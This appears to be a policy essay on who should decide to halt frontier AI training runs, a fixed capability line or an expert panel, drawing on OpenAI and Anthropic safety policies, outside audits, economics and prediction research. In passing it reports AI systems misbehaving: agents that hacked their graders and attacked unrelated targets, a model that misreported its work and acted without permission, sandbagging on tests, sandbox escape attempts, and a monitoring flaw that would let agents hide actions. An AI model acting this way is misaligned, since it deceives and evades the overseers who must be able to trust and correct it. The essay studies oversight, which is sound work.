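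The guidelines cover technical safeguards, running the training job and investigating incidents. Developers should review training data, check that the software grading the model does not reward cheating, and have their own models attack the test environment to find gaps. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set blocking thresholds for this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still pretrain a larger model without a safety case.

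The approval process amounts to a small internal panel. Several senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

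thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the vetoes but would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to object does not sit at one level of management. The newsletter also doubts that completing everything on the list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. That is a fair worry about any list of safeguards, because a model could fail in a way that nobody listed.

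### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI wrote the question for Astra more than a year before the finding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, so someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and which attacks are "novel".

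A few days of internal evaluations showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity before OpenAI concluded on August 7 that it could not rule out this level, according to the statement quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* describes the contributing experts as outsiders, but the words Nairametrics quotes don't specify this.

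The tests had shown strong performance, but OpenAI used judgment in deciding to act before they were complete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. This resembles a bright-line rule that halts training when the top of the uncertainty interval crosses the line, except that OpenAI had no published interval and people judged how much doubt was too much. The firm classification followed on September 1, 25 days after the announcement.

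If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a strong consequence, but it has a large exception because OpenAI writes the standard. The company did not stop all work on Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that some training and evaluations already met the stricter requirements, while many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

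Most of the people with formal roles in such a finding work for OpenAI. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group's role may be optional in some cases, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the group "may" review determinations about whether protections are sufficient.

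### Claude Opus 5.5 and surveys of staff

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's report on the model's testing and risks. In it, Anthropic found that the model had reached one of the company's chemical and biological thresholds but not the next, and that there had been no sustained doubling of research speed.

Each finding needed a different kind of judgment. Tests can show that a model answers difficult questions about weapons, but someone has to estimate how much those answers would help a real attacker. Finding that the model has not reached the next threshold is harder, because its failure on a test may reflect a weak harness or too little effort by the testers. The finding on research speed relies least on test scores, because a benchmark can measure how fast a model completes a task but not whether a whole company is making discoveries twice as fast, or whether a one-month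 speedup will last. Anthropic made all three findings about its own model. Its wording also placed the burden of proof differently from OpenAI's in August, since "not reached" is a more confident conclusion than "cannot rule out".

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about its models' research ability. In November 2025, it asked 18 employees about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool. None thought the model had reached the threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Two called it a near-complete replacement for such a researcher, with significant limitations, and nine said it had at least doubled their productivity. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and none thought that better software around the model could make it a replacement within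 three months.

These surveys are weak evidence for a halt decision, although they are useful because people who work with a model all day notice failures that a benchmark misses. The 18 employees were not a random sample, and they worked for the company whose model was under review. Even with a random sample of 18, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about 15% of their colleagues disagreeing. People are also poor at estimating how much faster a tool makes them. A panel could easily improve on this by also asking outsiders, collecting answers anonymously and comparing the claimed time savings with records of completed work.

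### Evidence that no single test records

The main argument for a panel is that it can use evidence nobody thought to turn into a test. The break-in at Hugging Face did little economic damage and hurt no one, so a threshold on harm would have missed it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, looked instead at the agents' behaviour. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei argued that a more capable group with the same tendencies could cause catastrophic damage, and gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. No score would have produced this inference about future models from the odd behaviour of present ones.

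An expert panel can also combine signs that are too weak to act on separately. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that a model is past the danger level. It then learns of three signs, each twice as likely if the model is past that level than if it isn't: an unexplained jump in a coding score, a strange incident in training, and a warning from an experienced tester. One sign alone raises the probability to 18%. All three raise it to 47%, provided they are independent. If the tester's warning was a reaction to the incident, the panel has counted the same evidence twice.

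OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra relied on a combination of this kind. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The decision applied only to the release, and OpenAI planned to keep training from the same base model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. It is therefore a better example of people combining evidence than of a safety panel overruling commercial interests.

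A panel can also correct for misleading tests. If a model deliberately underperforms when it recognises an evaluation, OpenAI should, under its Preparedness Framework, either find a way around this or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability. Choosing that limit takes judgment, as does interpreting test results. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. That rate could reflect a harmless quirk of the test or a serious tendency, and a panel would have to read the transcripts to tell which. But a panel that wants training to continue can use the same discretion to explain away each warning sign.

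### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

OpenAI and Anthropic judged their own models in all of these findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI, where two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously.

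The Astra finding is a partial counterexample, since the company reached an inconvenient conclusion about its own product and announced it the next day. But reporting extraordinary capability also helps a company advertise its model. Reporting that a model is deceptive or uncontrollable has no such benefit, so it would be a harder test of a developer's honesty.

As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company with continuing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Three accounts describe what evaluators have received so far: Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat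 Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company and timing | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, one person each | OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | Internal code and documents, some technical staff | Escorted on site; public summary only; could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR, six people | Anthropic, announced in October | Internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can ask to remove narrow categories, such as customer data |
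| Apollo Research, six people | OpenAI, four months, agreed in November | Selected saved copies of models, training data, monitoring systems | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | OpenAI, agreed in November | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest RL run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks, agreed in November | Alignment tests and their results, safety-case documents | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
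| Goodfire | OpenAI, agreed in November | The internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In three weeks, even with narrow access, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. A panel relying on OpenAI's own account would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. OpenAI received the full 61-page report.

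METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the promise. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six-person team is too small to audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of its time keeping up with the laboratory's documents.

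The November evaluators at OpenAI cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether it follows its own safety commitments, thezvi notes. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, which says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Still, their complaint is consistent with the published terms, which let OpenAI agree the scope before each assessment begins.

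Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

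Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on what companies say. They also want a finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails, since it can become misleading within days or weeks. This matters especially for a model still in training, because the developer will have changed the model since saving the copy that the panel judged.

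In all of the reported arrangements, the company decides whether to halt training, and outside evaluators have no vote. They can give a panel better evidence, and METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic.

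## Whether a fixed line withstands political and commercial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic still decide for themselves whether to halt training, and they face that decision when they have the most to lose by halting. Supporters of a bright line want developers to decide earlier, before a valuable model is at stake. Lawyers and economists have long studied the choice between setting a rule in advance and judging each case as it arises, in areas such as speed limits and inflation.

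### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a law a rule if it sets out exactly what it forbids before people act, and a standard if a court decides that afterwards. A limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the two by this difference in timing. A bright line is therefore a rule, and a panel asked whether a model is "too dangerous to train further" applies a standard.

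Kaplow's economic argument compares the cost of settling the content of a law before and after people act. A rule is expensive to write, because its authors have to study the conduct in advance. A standard is cheap to write, but everyone subject to it has to guess how a court will apply it, and the court has to investigate each case afresh. Suppose it costs F to write the rule, cᵣ to apply it to one case, and cₛ to apply a standard to one case. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases, n, is large enough:

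n > F / (cₛ − cᵣ)

If a good test cost $20 million to design and $0.5 million to run, and a panel review cost $2.5 million, the test would be cheaper after ten uses. A developer that tested a saved copy every month would reach that point within a year. But if the test went out of date each year, the parties would have to pay the $20 million again, and most of the savings would disappear. These figures are invented, and the harm from a wrong decision would probably matter far more than any of them.

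Rules also tend to cover too much and too little. A speed limit of 55 keeps a careful driver from going faster on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 50 in fog. For a halt trigger, these errors are false halts and missed crossings. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of timing because it comes mostly from the rule's simplicity. A speed limit could include a lower limit for fog, and a bright line could include a second test or an exemption for models trained without internet access. Each addition would make the line more accurate but give a developer something new to dispute.

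### Why a sensible promise can be hard to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a wise and honest policymaker can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by committing to a rule. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this protection, so they build, and the government pays for flood defences that should never have been needed. If it could bind itself never to build them, people would live elsewhere.

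In simplified notation, let S be social welfare, x₁ what people do at the start, and π₂ the policy the government chooses later. A government that waits takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that:

∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan made in advance also counts the effect of the expected policy on what people do at the start:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂) × (dS/dx₁) = 0

The extra term is the benefit of a promise that people believe. By the time the government has to act, x₁ is in the past, so the government no longer has a reason to count that benefit and has an incentive to break the promise.

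If an authority can choose whether to halt training, a developer may have less reason to build safeguards. Suppose the developer can spend 1 on safeguards before a run. If its model crosses the danger level without them, continuing does expected harm of 3, while halting delays benefits, a loss of 5 to society. An authority that decides at that point will let training continue. The developer foresees this and doesn't build the safeguards, so society faces an expected harm of 3 that spending 1 would have avoided. If the authority had to halt the run, and a halt would cost the developer more than 1, the developer would build the safeguards and training could continue.

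This argument holds only if the developer can prepare. If nobody knows how to build the safeguards, a binding promise can only discourage the developer from starting the run. Kydland and Prescott also assume that the policymaker understands the effects of each policy, and that assumption doesn't hold for AI. The parties may discover that they put the line in the wrong place, and a promise they can't change would keep it there.

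The argument doesn't require a number, either. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government that promises low inflation is tempted to inflate a little to reduce unemployment. The public expects this, so inflation rises and unemployment doesn't fall. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which the two shared, treats this as a time-consistency problem common to many policy decisions. Many governments have since responded by making their central banks independent, which leaves the decision to expert judgment but takes it away from the people with the strongest reason to break the promise.

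### Five premises behind a bright line

The case that a bright line would withstand pressure rests on five premises:

1. Pressure to keep training is greatest when a model crosses the line.
2. The parties agreed on the line before they knew whose model it would stop.
3. Nobody can bend the measurement.
4. Nobody can rewrite the line in time.
5. Breaking the agreement is visible and costly.

Pressure probably does rise as a model approaches the line. By then the developer has paid for much of the run, and a model capable enough to trigger a halt is usually one that customers would want. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its November delay. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a compulsory halt with no end date, because Anthropic chose the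 length of its delay and had not yet started the run. A developer that expects to reach a line also has a reason to change it early, because the change looks less like an escape if no model has reached the line.

The parties will often have a good idea of whom a line would stop. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and published scores show roughly who is ahead. The leader would want a higher line and its rivals a lower one. The parties know less about who will be leading in three years, so the premise that they don't know whom a line would stop is more plausible for a line far above current scores.

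METR's measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours under one scoring rule and over 270 under another. A developer under pressure could therefore dispute the scoring before it had to argue against the line itself.

### The EU's deficit limit

Since the 1990s, European Union treaties have set a fixed line for government borrowing, with a reference value of 3% of national income for a country's annual deficit. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and possible fines for countries that use the euro. Germany had pushed for the pact because it feared that other countries would borrow too much, but by 2002 Germany and France were both over the line. Germany had helped write the rule without expecting to be caught by it, as the second premise requires, but this did not make it more willing to accept the consequences.

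In November 2003 the European Commission, which polices the limit, recommended giving both countries formal notice to cut their deficits, the last stage before sanctions. Finance ministers had to approve this by a two-thirds majority of weighted votes. France and Germany could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. On November 25 the recommendations failed to win enough votes. The ministers instead put both procedures on hold, after the two governments promised to bring their deficits below 3% by 2005.

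The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled the conclusions that had put the procedures on hold, because the ministers had departed from the process set out in the pact. But it dismissed the Commission's complaint that they had failed to adopt its recommendations, because the ministers' failure to reach a majority was not a decision it could annul. The ministers could therefore still decline to act. That December the Commission concluded that no further steps were needed for the time being.

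Neither France nor Germany paid a fine for exceeding the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP, and in 2005 EU governments rewrote the Stability and Growth Pact, which enforces it. They kept the limit but widened the exceptions for weak growth, told the Commission to consider "other relevant factors", and allowed longer deadlines for correcting a deficit.

This supports the fourth premise in a narrow sense, because the formal rewriting took well over a year, longer than a developer with a model already in training could have waited. The ministers didn't need to rewrite anything in 2003, however, because the pact required a vote before any sanction. Everyone agreed that the deficits exceeded 3%, but the sanction still depended on that vote, so the limit's failure is weaker evidence about a trigger that needs no vote.

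In 2011 the EU tried to make sanctions more automatic by having any fine the Commission recommended take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. In 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. Because the new rule made it harder for ministers to block a fine, the easiest way to avoid one was through the Commission's recommendation. An AI agreement would face the same problem if someone had to certify a test score before a halt took effect.

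### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic could change its own line without a court ruling or a vote by governments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied a model's capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the company's safety work fell too far behind to meet the policy's requirements. The pledge covered deployment as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

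Anthropic had loosened the terms of its pledge before dropping it. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests named in advance because it thought they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It began requiring a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. By May 2025, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not automatically call for a pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were in place.

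Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, made the commitment to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
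| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| It is in a close race with a less careful competitor | No specific commitment to delay |

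Commercial pressure would be strongest in the situation described in the last row. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation applies, and concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had come to prioritize competitiveness over AI safety. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable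 state attackers "currently not possible".

The policy also says that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These reasons may be sound, and they are also what one would expect from Kydland and Prescott's work. A promise that seemed wise to Anthropic in 2023 no longer looked best, and nothing stopped the company from changing it. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. A numerical threshold would have removed some of the ambiguity about when to stop, but it would not have eased the worry about competitors.

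The old policy was less mechanical than Semafor's term "binary trigger" suggests. Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, and it always decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself, but it doesn't show that a group of developers could as easily withdraw from a numerical limit they had agreed on together.

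Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, was the policy's fourth update in less than five months. In February, a model met the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the threshold required either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but other factors kept the overall pace of progress flat.

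Some of these changes were sensible repairs, and others strengthened oversight. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover. But the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If changes took effect only six months after publication, the company could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't easily change the line for a model already in training.

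Amodei's November proposals suggest that a developer will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company relax its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. Under section 4.3, OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but it must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

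The clause changes what has to happen after a model crosses the capability threshold, not the threshold itself. If a rival's release lets OpenAI lower the standard of safeguards for a Critical model, a halt can end sooner. The developer with the weakest safeguards would then set the level that everyone else has to exceed. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors in this way, which could weaken standards across the industry.

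OpenAI's conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's new policy in one respect, because a rival must release a system, not just train one. They also require OpenAI to make its use of the clause public. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. A joint agreement binding every leading developer to the same halt could remove much of the reason for such a clause. The parties would still have to decide what to do about a developer that stayed outside.

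### What it costs to break a line

Weakening a commitment is easier to see when the limit is a number. Anyone could notice if the parties raised a limit from two months to four, but few people would notice if they began to interpret "adequate safeguards" more loosely. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from reasonable adaptation unless there is a record of changes. Anthropic publishes such a record. Even with a numerical limit, though, outsiders can only see that a model in training has crossed it if someone publishes the model's score.

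A company may suffer little harm from being seen to break a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have since broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. This opposition does hurt a company that recruits people who care about safety, though the protest was about AI systems building their successors, not the rewritten pledge. The company was still able to list on the stock market.

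The legal penalties are small too. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine would hardly influence a decision about a leading model, and a company that rewrites its framework first may not have violated it.

The fifth premise therefore seems weakest for voluntary policies. A treaty or a law could set a larger penalty, but the deficit case shows that governments may decline to impose one on a powerful member. A bright line is more likely to hold if the halt takes effect without anyone's approval and only people who gain nothing from further training can lift it.

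### Whether a panel would hold out better

An expert panel has to make its finding when pressure is greatest, and it knows whose training run it would halt. It can also give way without visibly breaking a rule. A member who wants to avoid a halt can say the evidence is not yet strong enough, and outsiders can't easily tell this from honest doubt. Bank supervisors have faced a similar temptation to be lenient with failing banks. How well a panel resists depends mostly on who appoints, pays and can remove its members, and who controls the information they see.

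Under Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its risk reports, reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in the company. The people who carry out a review and their superiors may not have one either, and they may not be relatives or partners of anyone who works there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They may publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, and it can also request a review.

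These protections cover people who comment on a decision but not the people who make it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so it has considerable control over when the requirement applies.

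Most companies have fewer internal checks than this. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The European Central Bank protects its decision-makers from political pressure much better than the EU protected its deficit limit. Members of the bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, so they don't have to worry about reappointment. Only the Court of Justice can remove them early, for serious misconduct or because they can no longer do the job. The finance ministers who voted in 2003, by contrast, belonged to governments that might need the same leniency one day. An AI panel could copy the bank's terms, provided they lasted much longer than a training run and ended at different times, so that no government or company could replace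 the whole panel at once.

The bank also keeps its members' votes secret, partly to protect the heads of national central banks from pressure at home. Secrecy makes it harder to punish a panel member for voting to halt, and harder to buy a vote, because the buyer can't check how the member voted. It works less well on a small panel, where a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote. Secrecy also prevents the public from learning that one member always sides with developers. Publishing the panel's reasons and the number of votes on each side, but not the names, would preserve some accountability. If the panel reached different conclusions about similar models, it would have to explain why.

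Money can weaken these protections. If each developer paid for its own reviews, a reviewer known for halting runs might lose customers. The parties could instead charge every developer a fixed amount and set the panel's budget for several years, so that no single finding affected its income. Panel members could still hope for jobs at the companies they judge, so the parties might also need to make them wait before accepting one.

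A panel with secure jobs and an independent budget would still need its own information. Anthropic's internal experts write the risk reports that outsiders review, so reviewers can receive an almost complete report and still miss a problem that the staff overlooked or left out. The panel would therefore have to test saved copies of the model, read the monitoring records and speak to staff without a manager present. If the developer could refuse any of these and continue the run, it could weaken the panel's finding without pressuring any of its members.

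## Whether a fixed formula judges better than experts

Even a panel whose independence protects it from pressure can be wrong. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with fixed formulas for almost a century, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. This is probably the best general evidence for a bright line, though the formulas in those studies had advantages that no test of AI danger has.

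Researchers distinguish two ways of predicting from evidence. In clinical prediction, people think the evidence over, often discuss it, and reach a conclusion. In mechanical prediction, an explicit rule always turns the same evidence into the same conclusion. The methods differ only in how they get from evidence to conclusion, so a mechanical rule can use a doctor's impression as an input. A bright line is about the simplest mechanical rule possible. A panel's finding is clinical unless the panel combines its members' estimates by a formula such as Cooke's.

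### What the comparisons found

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the research back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. An expert panel that was similarly weak at predicting failure would make a poor halt trigger, because the trigger exists to catch failures.

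Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula was at least as accurate as the experts in all but one. Meehl credited that one to the experts, but it should have counted as a draw because of a statistical error. In one study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and personal histories. An equation that used only school grades and an aptitude score did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

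Another study compared predictions of how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. A 30-item scale put 81% of them in the right category, while psychiatrists got 45% right. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, of the kind they formed every day, and the scale combined the items using fixed weights that its designer had chosen by judgment.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) extended the review to nearly 100 studies. In one example that resembles a bright-line test, a rule for telling psychosis from neurosis added three scores from a personality test, subtracted two others, and compared the total with a fixed cut-off. The rule was right 70% of the time, while 29 judges averaged 62% and none matched it. According to the article, a fair comparison requires testing a formula on new cases, not the ones used to build it.

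The largest comparison is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000). They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s in which both people and a mechanical rule had predicted something about health or behaviour, and found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. The predictions included medical diagnoses, parole violations and bankruptcies. The team excluded any study in which the two methods judged different cases or the formula had information the experts lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the experts had information the formula lacked.

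The team counted a study as favoring the formula or the experts only if the median difference in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In Grove and Meehl's summary, 64 studies favored the formula, 8 favored the experts, and 64 showed roughly equal accuracy. Across all the studies, the formula was about 10% more accurate than the experts. Other analyses of the data put the formula substantially ahead in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%.

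The eight studies in which experts did better than the formula had no subject or profession in common. Training and experience made almost no difference to how well experts did against the formula, so appointing more senior people to a panel may not help much.

Grove and Meehl argue forcefully for formulas, but a separate meta-analysis of 67 studies by Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result, with a 13% gain in accuracy for statistical methods in the strictest sample. The two analyses probably share many studies. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that a good formula rarely does worse than experts and often does no better. Grove and Meehl count draws in the formula's favour because it is cheaper to use. That matters in a busy clinic, but the cost of a panel is tiny next to the damage from wrongly halting or continuing a large training run.

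### Why formulas do well

One advantage of a formula is consistency. Experts who see the same file on two days may reach different conclusions because they are tired, have just seen a memorable case, or read the facts in a different order. Suppose an expert weighs the evidence well and, if perfectly consistent, would make predictions that correlate 0.60 with the truth. Inconsistency lowers this to:

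actual correlation = 0.60 × √r

Here r is the correlation between the expert's answers on two readings of the same files. If r is 0.64, the correlation between the expert's answers and the truth falls to 0.48.

A panel can recover much of this loss by averaging its members' judgments. Five such experts would together reach about 0.57 if their random lapses were unrelated. Many of the studies compared a formula with individuals, so they may understate what a well-run panel can do. But averaging removes only random lapses, so it doesn't help if all five experts have read the same misleading report.

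Formulas also keep their weights stable, whereas people let a vivid detail count heavily in one case and ignore it in the next. The exact weights matter less than choosing facts that bear on the outcome and treating them the same way each time. Grove and Meehl point to a large body of work in which equal weights, or even randomly scrambled ones, did remarkably well. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) describe earlier reviews as showing that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision. For a halt trigger, this suggests that experts are most useful for finding and rating the evidence, and least useful for forming the overall impression that a panel finding usually rests on.

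### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and the professor then breaks a leg, nobody should stick with the formula. A broken leg is too rare to appear in the data behind it, but anyone can see that the professor will probably stay home.

Experts see too many exceptions that seem to justify overruling a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report that clinicians who knew the formula's answer and could overrule it usually did worse than the formula alone. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling a yes-or-no formula helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrules. To improve on a formula that is right 80% of the time, an expert therefore needs to be quite good at spotting its failures.

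This changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a missed crossing does ten times as much harm as a false halt, a panel is justified in overruling the formula to stop a run whenever the chance that the model is past the danger level exceeds 1 in 11, and in overruling it to continue a run only when that chance is below 1 in 11. The clinical studies mostly measured accuracy and didn't weigh errors in this way, so they give little reason to forbid a panel from stopping a run that has passed the test. They give more reason to forbid it from continuing a run that has failed.

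A broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula because everyone knows its effect. AI evaluations fairly often turn up possible equivalents, but nobody knows the effects of most of the odd things AI models do. For example, reviewers could tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating that its measured time horizon was unreliable, but not whether it was too high or too low.

### What is missing for AI

Burgess could look up what had happened to each of 3,000 parolees, but nobody has a comparable list of AI models showing their test scores and which ones caused a catastrophe. Because these catastrophes have not occurred, researchers can't fit a formula to them or check whether a formula they invented predicts them.

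AI models also keep changing. A formula learned from one group of patients works for the next because people change slowly, but developers train each model to differ from the last. A new training method can stop a score from predicting an ability, as happened with log-perplexity when reasoning models arrived.

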